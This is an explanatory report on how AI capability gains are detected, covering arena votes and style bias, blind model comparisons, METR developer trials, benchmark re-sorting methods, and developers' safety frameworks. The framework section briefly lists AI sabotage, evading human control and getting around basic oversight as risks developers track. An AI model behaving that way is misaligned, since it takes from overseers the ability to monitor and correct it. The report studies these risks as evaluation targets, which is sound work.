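Users can prefer an answer without knowing whether it is right. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They compared the two answers in each vote, controlling for which models wrote them. Answers that were longer, had more bold text or used more varied vocabulary won more often. In an otherwise even contest, a typical lead in bold text (one standard deviation) went with a 52.6% chance of winning, and the same lead in vocabulary variety went with a 53.9% chance.

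These effects are small in any one vote, but they can greatly change a ranking in which many models have similar ratings. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features they had measured, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. However, the adjustment can remove quality along with style, because a longer answer may be more complete. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better than the original. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

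*RSI Arena* (2026) had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Across ten models, user ratings correlated with benchmark progress (0.73) and with the typical length of a model's answers (0.78). Ten models are too few to show which of the two mattered more to voters.

Sorting the votes by subject can reveal a different problem. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used software to group Chatbot Arena prompts by the skill they require, then ranked 64 models within each group. In a group about communication in sensitive contexts, two small models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, ranked far above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the prompts were toxic requests, which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 refused, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. An evaluator who saw only the ranking might have credited the small models with a communication skill they did not have.

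Ratings are also less reliable for comparing a model with its predecessor than for most other comparisons. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that ratings mispredict votes between closely related models, such as two versions of one model, although the overall order of the leaderboard is robust. Counting the direct votes between the two versions is safer than subtracting one rating from the other.

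The link between presentation and votes could arise because voters can't check the substance of an answer, or because they can check it and simply like clear formatting. A better test would have specialists and laypeople vote on the same expert-level answers and compare their choices.

### Blind tests of successive models

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, it reported three blind comparisons with GPT-4o, in which human testers preferred the new model's answer on 57%, 57% and 63% of the queries. Someone who tried both models on a single request could easily have concluded that the old one was better.

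GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and many users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within about a day. GPT-5 had scored far higher on tests. VentureBeat reported 94.6% against 71% on a mathematics competition, and 74.9% against 30.8% on real-world coding. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, then had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations with both models without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the rest ties.

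About 408 conversations favored GPT-4o and 366 went the other way. Surge AI describes this as a clear preference for GPT-4o, but by the calculation for gains and losses on test items, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight if people liked the models equally. An anonymous developer's website offered the public a similar blind test, and a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. That evidence is even weaker, because people who post their results are not a random sample.

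Both tests used the chat version of GPT-5, which answers without reasoning first, and Surge AI left out science and advanced reasoning. The results fit the idea that everyday requests don't reveal the difference between a good model and a better one, but they can't show whether people would have noticed the improvement on hard problems, because nobody asked the evaluators to try any.

Few users were in a position to notice it anyway, because much of the progress in the year before GPT-5 came from reasoning, and few people used reasoning models on a given day. According to figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which Willison (2025) quoted on his programming blog, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers did so before GPT-5. Soon after the launch, the figures were 7% and 24%.

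Even people who knew they were using GPT-5 might not have been using the version that led the rankings. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison also quoted, pointed out that GPT-5 came first on Artificial Analysis's ranking at its high reasoning setting but fell below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting. Unless users paid and knew which option to choose, they sometimes got the high setting and sometimes the minimal one, even within a single conversation.

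### Simple mistakes

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models for the kind of elementary mistake that people post online. The Google team started from widely shared posts about such mistakes and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Each question had to be easy to explain and easy for most people to answer, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five recent models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries.

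The finished test has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on every try at every variant in a family. They call this the floor of a model's performance. Most benchmarks measure the ceiling, which is what a model can do at least some of the time.

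A regular user will sooner or later see a model make a mistake. If a model gets each question right 97% of the time, someone who asks 20 unrelated questions has a 46% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. Everyday questions should produce fewer mistakes than that, because the test includes only questions that a model had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers on the test came from misreading pictures.

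The choice of model makes a large difference here too. Among 12 models the paper compares, some smaller and faster versions, the share of families a model got right every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A person using one of the weaker models would see far more failures on the same questions. Leading models also made significant progress on the test in the six months before its release in November 2026, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

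The exam shows that users can still find simple mistakes, but it did not test whether they remember mistakes better than successes. Chen and colleagues cite older research on customer satisfaction in which quality below expectations affected satisfaction more than quality above them. The same could well be true of chatbots.

Users' complaints can also be accurate but concern something other than capability. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, although the model was close to the top of the rankings. He wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The rankings gave no reason to expect these complaints, which on their own might suggest that the model had got worse at everything.

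### A timed trial with programmers

Programmers ought to be better judges than most users, because they can run a model's code and see whether it works. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's test of how well programmers judge the help they get. The test was an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without access to a model.

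Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

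The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. On a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have thought they had finished in 80 minutes when they had needed 119. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%, both further off than the developers' own forecast.

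With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. The developers also knew their code unusually well and worked to very high standards, which left the tools less room to help. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI was useless to programmers in general.

For detecting capability gains, the error in the developers' estimates matters more than the slowdown. They were experts judging their own work, yet they misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points, so they could hardly have been relied on to notice that a new model saved them another 5%.

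Participants in the timed trial credited AI with help it had not given them, whereas the claim that users miss gains would suggest that they'd underrate AI's help. Chatbot Arena's voters became less satisfied with models that had not changed. A survey of whether a model has improved could therefore err in either direction, and its organisers would have no simple way to correct it.

### The follow-up

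METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

The larger problem was that some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI halves the time needed for a third of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer holds back that third, the trial will show no effect from AI.

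METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

METR concluded that developers were probably getting more help from AI than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less cautious and says the new data suggest a material speedup. The first conclusion is easier to defend, because the measured results are consistent with no speedup and the case for a larger one rests on tasks METR did not get to measure.

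People may know roughly where AI helps them even when they are wrong about how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

### The change of view in December 2025

Around December 2025, programmers who relied heavily on coding agents came to see them as far more capable than a few months before. METR's trouble with its second trial is some of the best evidence of this shift in opinion. One developer said that doing too much work the old way was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

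Turning down paid work is stronger evidence than a favourable survey answer, because the developer gives up income. But it still shows only how much developers valued the tools, and developers in the first trial also valued the tools while being slowed down by them. It also cannot date the change to December, because METR's second trial began in August and METR describes the use of agents as growing throughout 2025.

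It makes sense that these users were among the first to notice, because most of the obstacles that hide gains from casual users did not apply to them. They gave the models long, difficult tasks, often with the newest tools, and could test the results.

Heavy users may also notice improvements that tests understate. The review *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* recommended the model for serious questions but called its benchmark results "solid, but not spectacular". This is one person's judgement, and METR's first trial is a reason to be careful with such judgements, but the review could prompt a testing team to look for the improvement.

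Tests had shown coding ability rising well before December 2025. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached about 72% a year earlier. Yet the experienced programmers in METR's first trial worked more slowly when they used the AI tools of early 2025. The benchmark showed the gain in capability early, but not when it would become useful in large, demanding projects.

Tests were also getting worse at measuring the size of any gain. METR tested the models of late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on an expanded set of tasks that it had built because the earlier ones were too short. By early 2026, models had nearly saturated that set as well.

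## Re-sorting existing test results by skill

An evaluator who suspects that an average hides a narrow gain can check without writing a new test if someone has recorded which items each model got right. The evaluator can sort the items into groups by skill and compare the models on each group. This takes little extra work because the models have already answered. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU-Pro*, for example, is a public record of right and wrong answers to one widely used benchmark.

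MMLU-Pro is a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most of which have ten answer options, across 14 subjects. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested more than 50 models, prompting them to reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, up from 63.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the rise in six of the subjects, using question counts from a presentation by Wenhu Chen, who co-created the benchmark.

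| Subject | Questions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 969 | 35.9% | 55.0% | +19.1 |
| Physics | 1,299 | 61.0% | 74.7% | +13.7 |
| Mathematics | 1,351 | 62.8% | 76.1% | +13.3 |
| History | 381 | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 |
| Psychology | 798 | 78.3% | 79.2% | +0.9 |
| Law | 1,101 | 51.2% | 51.0% | −0.2 |
| Whole test | 12,032 | 63.7% | 72.6% | +8.9 |

GPT-4o improved most in engineering, by 19 points, and not at all in law. Even without pairing, the standard error of the engineering difference is only about 2.2 points, so chance can't explain the gain. But engineering is a large field, and many benchmarks have no subject labels, so researchers have looked for automatic ways to sort items more finely.

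### Labels by subject

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduced BenchHub, which pools 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages. A small language model trained for the task labels each item by subject (64 narrow categories within six broad ones), by type of skill, and by whether it concerns a particular culture. In validation, it labeled the subject correctly 87% of the time. Wrong labels make a narrow gain look smaller. If one in eight items in a category belongs elsewhere and scores on those items did not improve, a 50-point gain on the rest appears as 44 points.

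BenchHub tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English items. In 31 of the 105 possible pairs of models (29.5%), the model that did better on Science did worse on Art & Sports.

A swap counts the same whether the two models are one point apart in each direction or ten, so the number of swaps doesn't show how large the differences were. Among pairs with similar overall scores, the typical pair differed by 1.2 points overall but by an average of 4.7 points within each subject. Similar overall scores are therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good at a given subject.

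### Skills read from written solutions

A subject label describes what a question is about, which may differ from the skills needed to answer it. A model can fail a chemistry question because it gets the arithmetic wrong. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024), Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues had GPT-4o write a step-by-step solution to each question and label each step with the skills it uses, at several levels of detail. A step in a music question might get the labels "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition".

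GPT-4o labeled the skills in 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks, and items that shared a skill were put into the same slice. After near-duplicate skill names were merged, 332 slices had at least 100 items. Three other models judged 94% of a sample of labels relevant. The rate was about the same for items that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, so its wrong answers hardly affected the labels.

Three leading models of mid-2024 had overall scores within 0.4% of each other, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. To test whether such differences carried over to other questions, Moayeri and colleagues gave each question to the model that had done best on other questions that tested the same skills. This method scored 62.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 59.5% for the best single model. Such a gain would be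 unlikely if the differences were mostly noise.

Each item has about 15 skill labels on average, so a poor score on the items for one skill may be due to another skill those items require. The researchers checked for this by turning single solution steps into short questions and asking models each question five times. Models contradicted themselves more often on the skills where they had scored badly.

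The study also compared successive models and found what looks like a very large gain in a narrow skill. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 3 Opus by nearly 50% at "understanding legal procedures", while Gemini 1.5 Pro did not improve on its predecessor at all. If the 50% means percentage points, luck is not a plausible explanation. On a slice of 100 items, gains would have to outnumber losses by 50, which puts z at 5 or more. That result would remain significant even after correcting for a search of all 332 slices.

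It is less clear that the models had become so much better at law. Moayeri and colleagues told them to be concise and give only the letter of the answer. When Wang and colleagues let models reason first, Claude 3 Opus already got 53.5% of the law questions right, and a 50-point gain from there would exceed 100%. Either Opus did far worse when it could not reason, or the 50% is a relative increase.

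Another reason for doubt is that GPT-4o's largest gains in the skill-slice study were also in law, yet the table above shows no gain in law when the models could reason. Both results come from the same questions, because the study took its slices for these comparisons from text-only items and MMLU-Pro was its only text-only benchmark. Some of the leap is probably a gain in answering legal questions without reasoning through them, a narrower ability than the slice's name suggests.

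### Trees built from the meaning of items

A slice called "algebra" may be too broad to reveal a narrow gain, and one called "factoring quartic polynomials" may contain three items. A tree lets the evaluator look at both levels. EvalTree, the software with which Zeng and colleagues sorted the Chatbot Arena prompts, builds one in four stages:

1. A language model writes a short phrase describing the skill that each item requires.
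2. Another model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, with similar lists for phrases of similar meaning.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups with similar lists, then divides each group again, down to single items.
4. A language model describes what the items in each group have in common, working from the smallest groups up.

EvalTree then works down from the top, testing whether a model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a level the evaluator has chosen. It reports a group only if accuracy in every reasonably large subgroup is also significantly below that level. Otherwise it would report a weakness in algebra when the model had trouble only with abstract algebra. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements right but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry.

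Methods for finding a model's weaknesses are hard to check because nobody knows a real model's true weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues therefore invented results for an imaginary model with weaknesses they had chosen, then measured how well each method recovered them. EvalTree recovered them more accurately than the two alternatives they tried.

The same procedure can also identify strengths. However, it runs many tests, and Zeng and colleagues do not correct for multiple comparisons. They leave evaluators to account for this when choosing the significance level, so an evaluator who chooses a lenient level should expect some of the reported groups to be due to chance.

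### Trees built from models' results

EvalTree assumes that items with similar descriptions are similar for a model. They may not be: two arithmetic questions can differ only in the size of the numbers, and a model may handle one and fail the other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, let the models' results decide which similarities matter. Their method starts with a table of every model's score on every item and then proceeds as follows:

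1. A language model reads the questions and reference answers, but no model's results. It proposes ten rules for dividing the items, each with two to five groups. A rule might concern topic, answer format or the number of reasoning steps.
2. The language model assigns every item to a group under each rule.
3. The software scores each rule by how consistent it makes each model's results within the groups, and by how far it separates the models from one another.
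4. It keeps the best rule, divides the items accordingly and repeats the process within each group. It stops when the groups become too small or no rule adds enough.

The score in step 3 is called the gain:

G = α × IntraGain + (1 − α) × InterGain

IntraGain = V(B) − Σ wₖV(Bₖ)

InterGain = Σ wₖS(Bₖ) − S(B)

B is the group before the split, Bₖ is one of the new groups, and wₖ is the share of B's items that go into Bₖ. V is the variance of a model's scores within a group, averaged over the models. V is zero when every model gets all the items right or all of them wrong. S is the variance of the models' average scores, so it is large when some models do much better than others. The weight α is 0.5 by default.

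Suppose two models each get 10 of 20 items right, and a rule splits the items into ten with large numbers and ten without. Model A gets nine of the large-number items right and one of the others, while model B gets one of the large-number items right and nine of the others. Before the split, V is 0.25 and S is 0. Within each new group, V is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and S is 0.16, so IntraGain, InterGain and G are all 0.16. If both models had got nine of the large-number items right and one of the others, the rule would separate easy items from hard ones but would not separate the models, and G would be 0.08. If both models had five right answers in each group, G would be 0.

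The software also multiplies the gain by a penalty for uneven splits. Without the penalty, a rule could score well by putting nearly all the items in one group and a handful in another.

Some splits will look good by luck, and choosing the best of ten rules favours the lucky ones. Chen and colleagues therefore built each tree from 1,500 items and checked it on another 1,500. In one comparison, accuracy on the weak groups was still 13.6 points below the overall score on the new items. When the software chose at random among the same proposed rules, the difference was 1.5 points. This is good evidence that using test results to choose the rules helps to locate real weaknesses.

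The groups also kept roughly the same order of severity on the new items, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. For four of the five models on MMLU-Pro, the rank correlations were 0.80, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.80. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four, six, five and four groups gives exactly these values, so the rankings may have been very short.

### How many questions are behind a contrast

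TIDE found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.7 points apart overall on DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic. But GPT-5.4, the newer model, scored 41.2 points lower on large-number computation. It also did worse at basic arithmetic and at counting touchdowns, and better at picking out people and places.

Chen and colleagues do not report how many questions each group contains, but the percentages limit the possible sizes. On contract law in MMLU-Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.8%, or seven out of nine, and GPT-5.4 scored 88.9%, or eight out of nine. In any group of fewer than 150 questions, only a multiple of nine can produce both figures. The same arithmetic gives the smallest possible group for other comparisons.

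| Contrast | Reported result | Smallest group that fits | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 100% and 83.3% | 6 | 1 |
| Contract law, same models | 77.8% and 88.9% | 9 | 1 |
| Anatomy, same models | 81.0% and 61.9% | 21 | 4 |
| Large-number computation, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 41.2 points apart | 17 | 7 |

The true groups could be larger. The paper's appendix gives a minimum size of 100, which would mean at least 108 questions on contract law. But that minimum cannot have applied to the appendix's tree for BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. The tree has 31 final groups, which would need at least 3,100 questions, and it was built from 1,500.

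It is unlikely to have applied to contract law either. About 9% of MMLU-Pro questions are on law, or roughly 137 in a sample of 1,500. Contract law would have to make up nearly four fifths of these, even though the tree has a separate group for civil liability.

If the group had nine questions, the contract-law contrast is a difference of one answer, which is worthless as evidence. With 18 questions it would be two answers, which is hardly better. To show a significant result, an exact test needs six or more differences in one direction and none in the other, so the group would need at least 54 questions.

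The large-number result is stronger. If GPT-5.4 lost seven questions out of 17 and gained none, the p-value is 2/128, or about 0.016. However, Chen and colleagues picked this result out as the largest gap, and correcting for just the six groups they name in this comparison lowers the significance threshold to 0.008. If the model instead lost nine questions and gained two, the p-value rises to 0.065. DROP also asks several questions about each passage, so the seven lost questions may not be independent.

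A group of 34 with 14 losses and no gains would be convincing, but the published figures don't show whether that happened. An evaluator at OpenAI would have good reason to write a hundred new large-number questions and try both models on them. The existing result doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 had become worse at arithmetic, let alone by 41 points.

### Several abilities at once

Slices measure skills one at a time, though most test items require several. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimates skills together using cognitive diagnosis, a method from educational testing. It divides mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. One table records which of 41 models got each item right, and a second records which abilities each item requires. A language model fills in the second table, and experts check a tenth of it.

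The software then looks for the 35 ability scores per model that best account for the results. This is item response theory with many abilities instead of one, and a small neural network instead of the S-shaped curve. The network is designed so that more ability never lowers the predicted chance of a right answer. If a model passes most algebra items but fails those that also involve geometry, it should get a low score for geometry.

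The estimates predicted results on items that the software had not seen. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the software assigned the higher probability to the right one 80% to 89% of the time, or 77% to 86% when it had learned from a different benchmark. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Each ability still needs enough questions, even when all abilities are estimated together. Zhang and colleagues found that their estimates were weakest for abilities with fewer than ten questions. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in all three of the study's mathematics benchmarks. For 14 of those 19, models' rankings agreed at least moderately across the benchmarks.

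That agreement is encouraging, but it could arise without separate abilities, because the rankings would also agree across benchmarks if some of the 41 models were simply better at everything. A more demanding test would check whether the 35 estimates predict which items each model gets right among models with the same overall score.

A December 2025 method for finding "competency gaps" groups test items by the concepts active in the model's internal computations as it processes them, rather than by its answers. It then looks for concepts associated with poor results. Outside evaluators can seldom use this method on the leading commercial models because they can't see the internals. Comparing an old model with a new one is also difficult, since a concept found in one may have no exact counterpart in the other.

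### Rewording the questions

A stored result usually shows how a model answered one wording of a question, and another wording might have produced a different answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, had a language model reword questions from six benchmarks and kept the versions that other models judged equivalent. They tested at least 18 models per benchmark on every version. This goes beyond re-sorting because it requires new answers, but evaluators don't have to invent new questions.

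They call the share of wordings that a model answers correctly the question's accessibility, A. Two further measures follow from it:

Access@k = the average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ over all questions

Reliable@k = the average of Aᵏ over all questions

Access@5 is the chance that a model gets at least one of five wordings of a question right, and Reliable@5 is the chance that it gets all five right. If one model answers half the wordings of every question correctly, and another correctly answers every wording of half the questions and none of the rest, both average 50%. The first has an Access@5 of 97% and a Reliable@5 of 3%, while the second scores 50% on both.

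Real models also differ in this way, though less sharply. In 53% of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders. On MMLU, the older test from which MMLU-Pro was developed, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average. But Llama 3.1 scored 9.3 points higher on Access@5, meaning it could answer more questions in at least one wording, and 10.0 points lower on Reliable@5, meaning it answered fewer dependably. Whether that counts as a capability gain depends on whether the user can try again and recognise a right answer.

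Changes can also cancel out across questions. Switching on the reasoning mode of Alibaba's Qwen3 models lowered their average MMLU accuracy by only 3 points, but 25% of the questions became more accessible and 32% less so.

An evaluator who finds a promising slice can also check it by rewording its questions and running both models again. For the typical model, the recorded result on about 11% of MMLU questions was the opposite of its result on most wordings. At that rate, about two results in a slice of 17 would be misleading. As with repeated runs, rewording doesn't make up for having few questions.

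### What re-sorting cannot find

No method of sorting can reveal an ability that no item tests, such as the invented model's new skill with lifts.

Benchmarks contain more than their names suggest. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 65% of BenchHub's English items fall outside the subjects that their benchmarks advertise. ToolBench, a test of using software tools, includes questions that require knowledge of old basketball teams. An evaluator may therefore find useful items in benchmarks that advertise a different subject.

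Within a specialised field, though, the items tend to be few and scattered. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, argue that even recent, difficult benchmarks leave large parts of each field untested. To fill the gaps, they treat each chapter of a textbook as one competency and have a language model generate new problems for it, writing each solution before its question. A second model checks the results. Experts who solved a random tenth of the problems found errors in 3% of those on machine learning and none in those on finance.

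Old results also become less useful as tests become saturated. By September 2026, the top score on MMLU-Pro was 92.4%, according to Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026), and Vals AI had archived the test.

Most of these methods look for weaknesses. EvalTree reports where a model does badly, and TIDE is mainly used for the same purpose. Suppose a model's accuracy in one group rises from 10% to 40% while its overall score stays at 80%. A search for weaknesses would flag the group both times, and the two reports would look much the same despite the fourfold gain.

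Evaluators could use the software to search for gains by entering how each item's result changed from the old model to the new one, instead of the new model's right and wrong answers.

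## How testing teams choose which abilities to track

A team has to build new tests to find gains that existing ones miss, but it can't build one for every ability a model might have. Teams concerned with safety usually start with a harm they want to prevent, then identify the skills a model would need to help cause it.

### From a threat to a test

The procedure that the Frontier Model Forum describes has four steps:

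1. The team and outside experts write a threat model for one kind of harm. It covers who might cause the harm, with what resources, and how.
2. They break the path to the harm into steps.
3. The experts use past cases to judge which step stops most people who try. This step is the bottleneck.
4. The team builds a test of the skill that the bottleneck requires, and has people of known ability take it for comparison.

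Suppose the threat is someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapon. Some steps need only published information, some need legally restricted materials, and some need practical laboratory skill. The experts may conclude that a lack of laboratory skill stops beginners, because their experiments fail and they can't tell why. The team then writes questions about diagnosing failed experiments in harmless procedures that require the same skill, and gives them to both the model and specialists.

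If the model scores far below the specialists, the team has some evidence that the barrier remains. If it matches them, a beginner using the model might still fail in the lab. The team can then run an uplift trial, or add safeguards without waiting for one.

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of step matters. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each of the first four and a 2% chance of completing the last. The chance of completing all five is 0.8⁴ × 0.02, or about 0.8%. A model that made one of the easier steps certain would raise this to 1.0%, while a model that raised the chance of completing the hardest step from 2% to 40% would raise it to 16%.

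The overall chance of success can stay low when a model helps with one hard step but not a second. If two steps each have a 2% chance of success and the model raises only one of them to 40%, the chance of completing both is 0.8%. This can happen when the second barrier is physical, such as access to restricted materials, which a test of the model's knowledge would not reveal.

The experts can also pick the wrong step. The Forum's example is a test of whether a model can come up with ideas for new biological threats. A model that fails it may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. Attackers could also combine two models, each supplying a skill the other lacks.

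### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules for choosing subdomains. OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
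- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with those actors, using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI uses "research categories" for abilities that don't meet its criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm, and it works on better threat models and tests for them.

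In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm rather than using such a checklist. For each path, it defines a critical level, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds. Two cover AI that could help people with basic training make known chemical and biological weapons, and AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The other two cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. The policy leaves the criteria for choosing threats to the risk reports the company publishes every three to six months.

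The 2025 text of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, names four risks that signatories must assess and requires them to look for others. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices match the code and a Californian law. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of those practices.

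The table compares these documents with the Forum's report, which describes common practice among developers and binds nobody. "Research" refers to OpenAI's research categories.

| Subdomain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code | Forum report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Named | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | No threshold | Tracked | Named | Covered |
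| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Tracked | Named | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Not named separately | Covered |
| Evading human control | Research | Tracked | Tracked | Named | Some developers |
| Manipulating people | Dropped | No threshold | Tracked, exploratory | Named | Not covered |

All five cover biological and chemical weapons, and all three developers track automated AI research. Anthropic is the only one of the three without a cyber threshold, but the Forum cites its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hacking challenges as an example of good practice.

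The developers disagree most about manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm and the company thought many remedies had to come from society as a whole. Google DeepMind includes manipulation but calls its threshold exploratory, and expects the harm to develop more slowly than others. The two companies could therefore agree on how persuasive a model is and still disagree about whether to track that ability.

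OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It split its old "model autonomy" category as well. Self-improvement became a tracked category, while acting alone over long periods and surviving without human help became research categories.

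Google DeepMind has expanded the list of abilities it tracks. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The current version adds manipulation and chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. It no longer has a separate heading for autonomy, but the company now tracks whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight.

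Anthropic now ties its tests less firmly to its decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy matched each level of capability with required safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The current version instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This lets testers replace a poor test, but makes it harder for outsiders to know in advance what result would count as a warning.

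OpenAI's list may change soon. In August 2026, the company promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It was still using the existing thresholds in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the higher of two levels, in cybersecurity.

### Choosing a test the team can use

An important subdomain can still be hard to test usefully. A team should prefer a test on which the best current model scores 30% to one on which it scores 90%, because the first leaves more room for scores to rise. Some developers also grade tasks by difficulty or give partial credit.

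Expert time limits how often a team can run a test. The Forum estimates that developers can compare a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks within days. Testing a bottleneck takes a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, and longer if the first results raise concerns. Trials that simulate much of an attack with human participants cost so much that the Forum suggests running them periodically rather than for every model.

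Developers use automated tests to decide where experts should spend their time. OpenAI runs them on every model its framework covers, and for each test it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. Its safety group can then ask for a "deep dive", which might include expert attacks on the model or a laboratory study. The automated tests should err towards false alarms, because an unnecessary second test does much less harm than a missed capability.

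Graders must also be able to tell good answers from bad ones. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. Anthropic also expects AI research to suit current models, and notes that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner.

Testing teams also choose which abilities to track by looking at what a developer is training a model to do. According to the Forum, assessment teams meet researchers to discuss which planned training runs might produce a jump in capability, considering each run's size, any new algorithms and whether the model will handle images or other media. Some developers exempt models trained with little computing power, but not if the training was specialised, for example mostly on biological sequences. If a developer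 is training a model for a particular skill, the team tracking that skill also needs new test items, because the model has probably practised on tasks like those in the public benchmarks.

### Getting a warning in time

A test that detects an ability only once it is dangerous leaves no time to prepare. Google DeepMind therefore sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. The alerts are meant to come early enough that a model won't reach the critical level unnoticed before the next full assessment.

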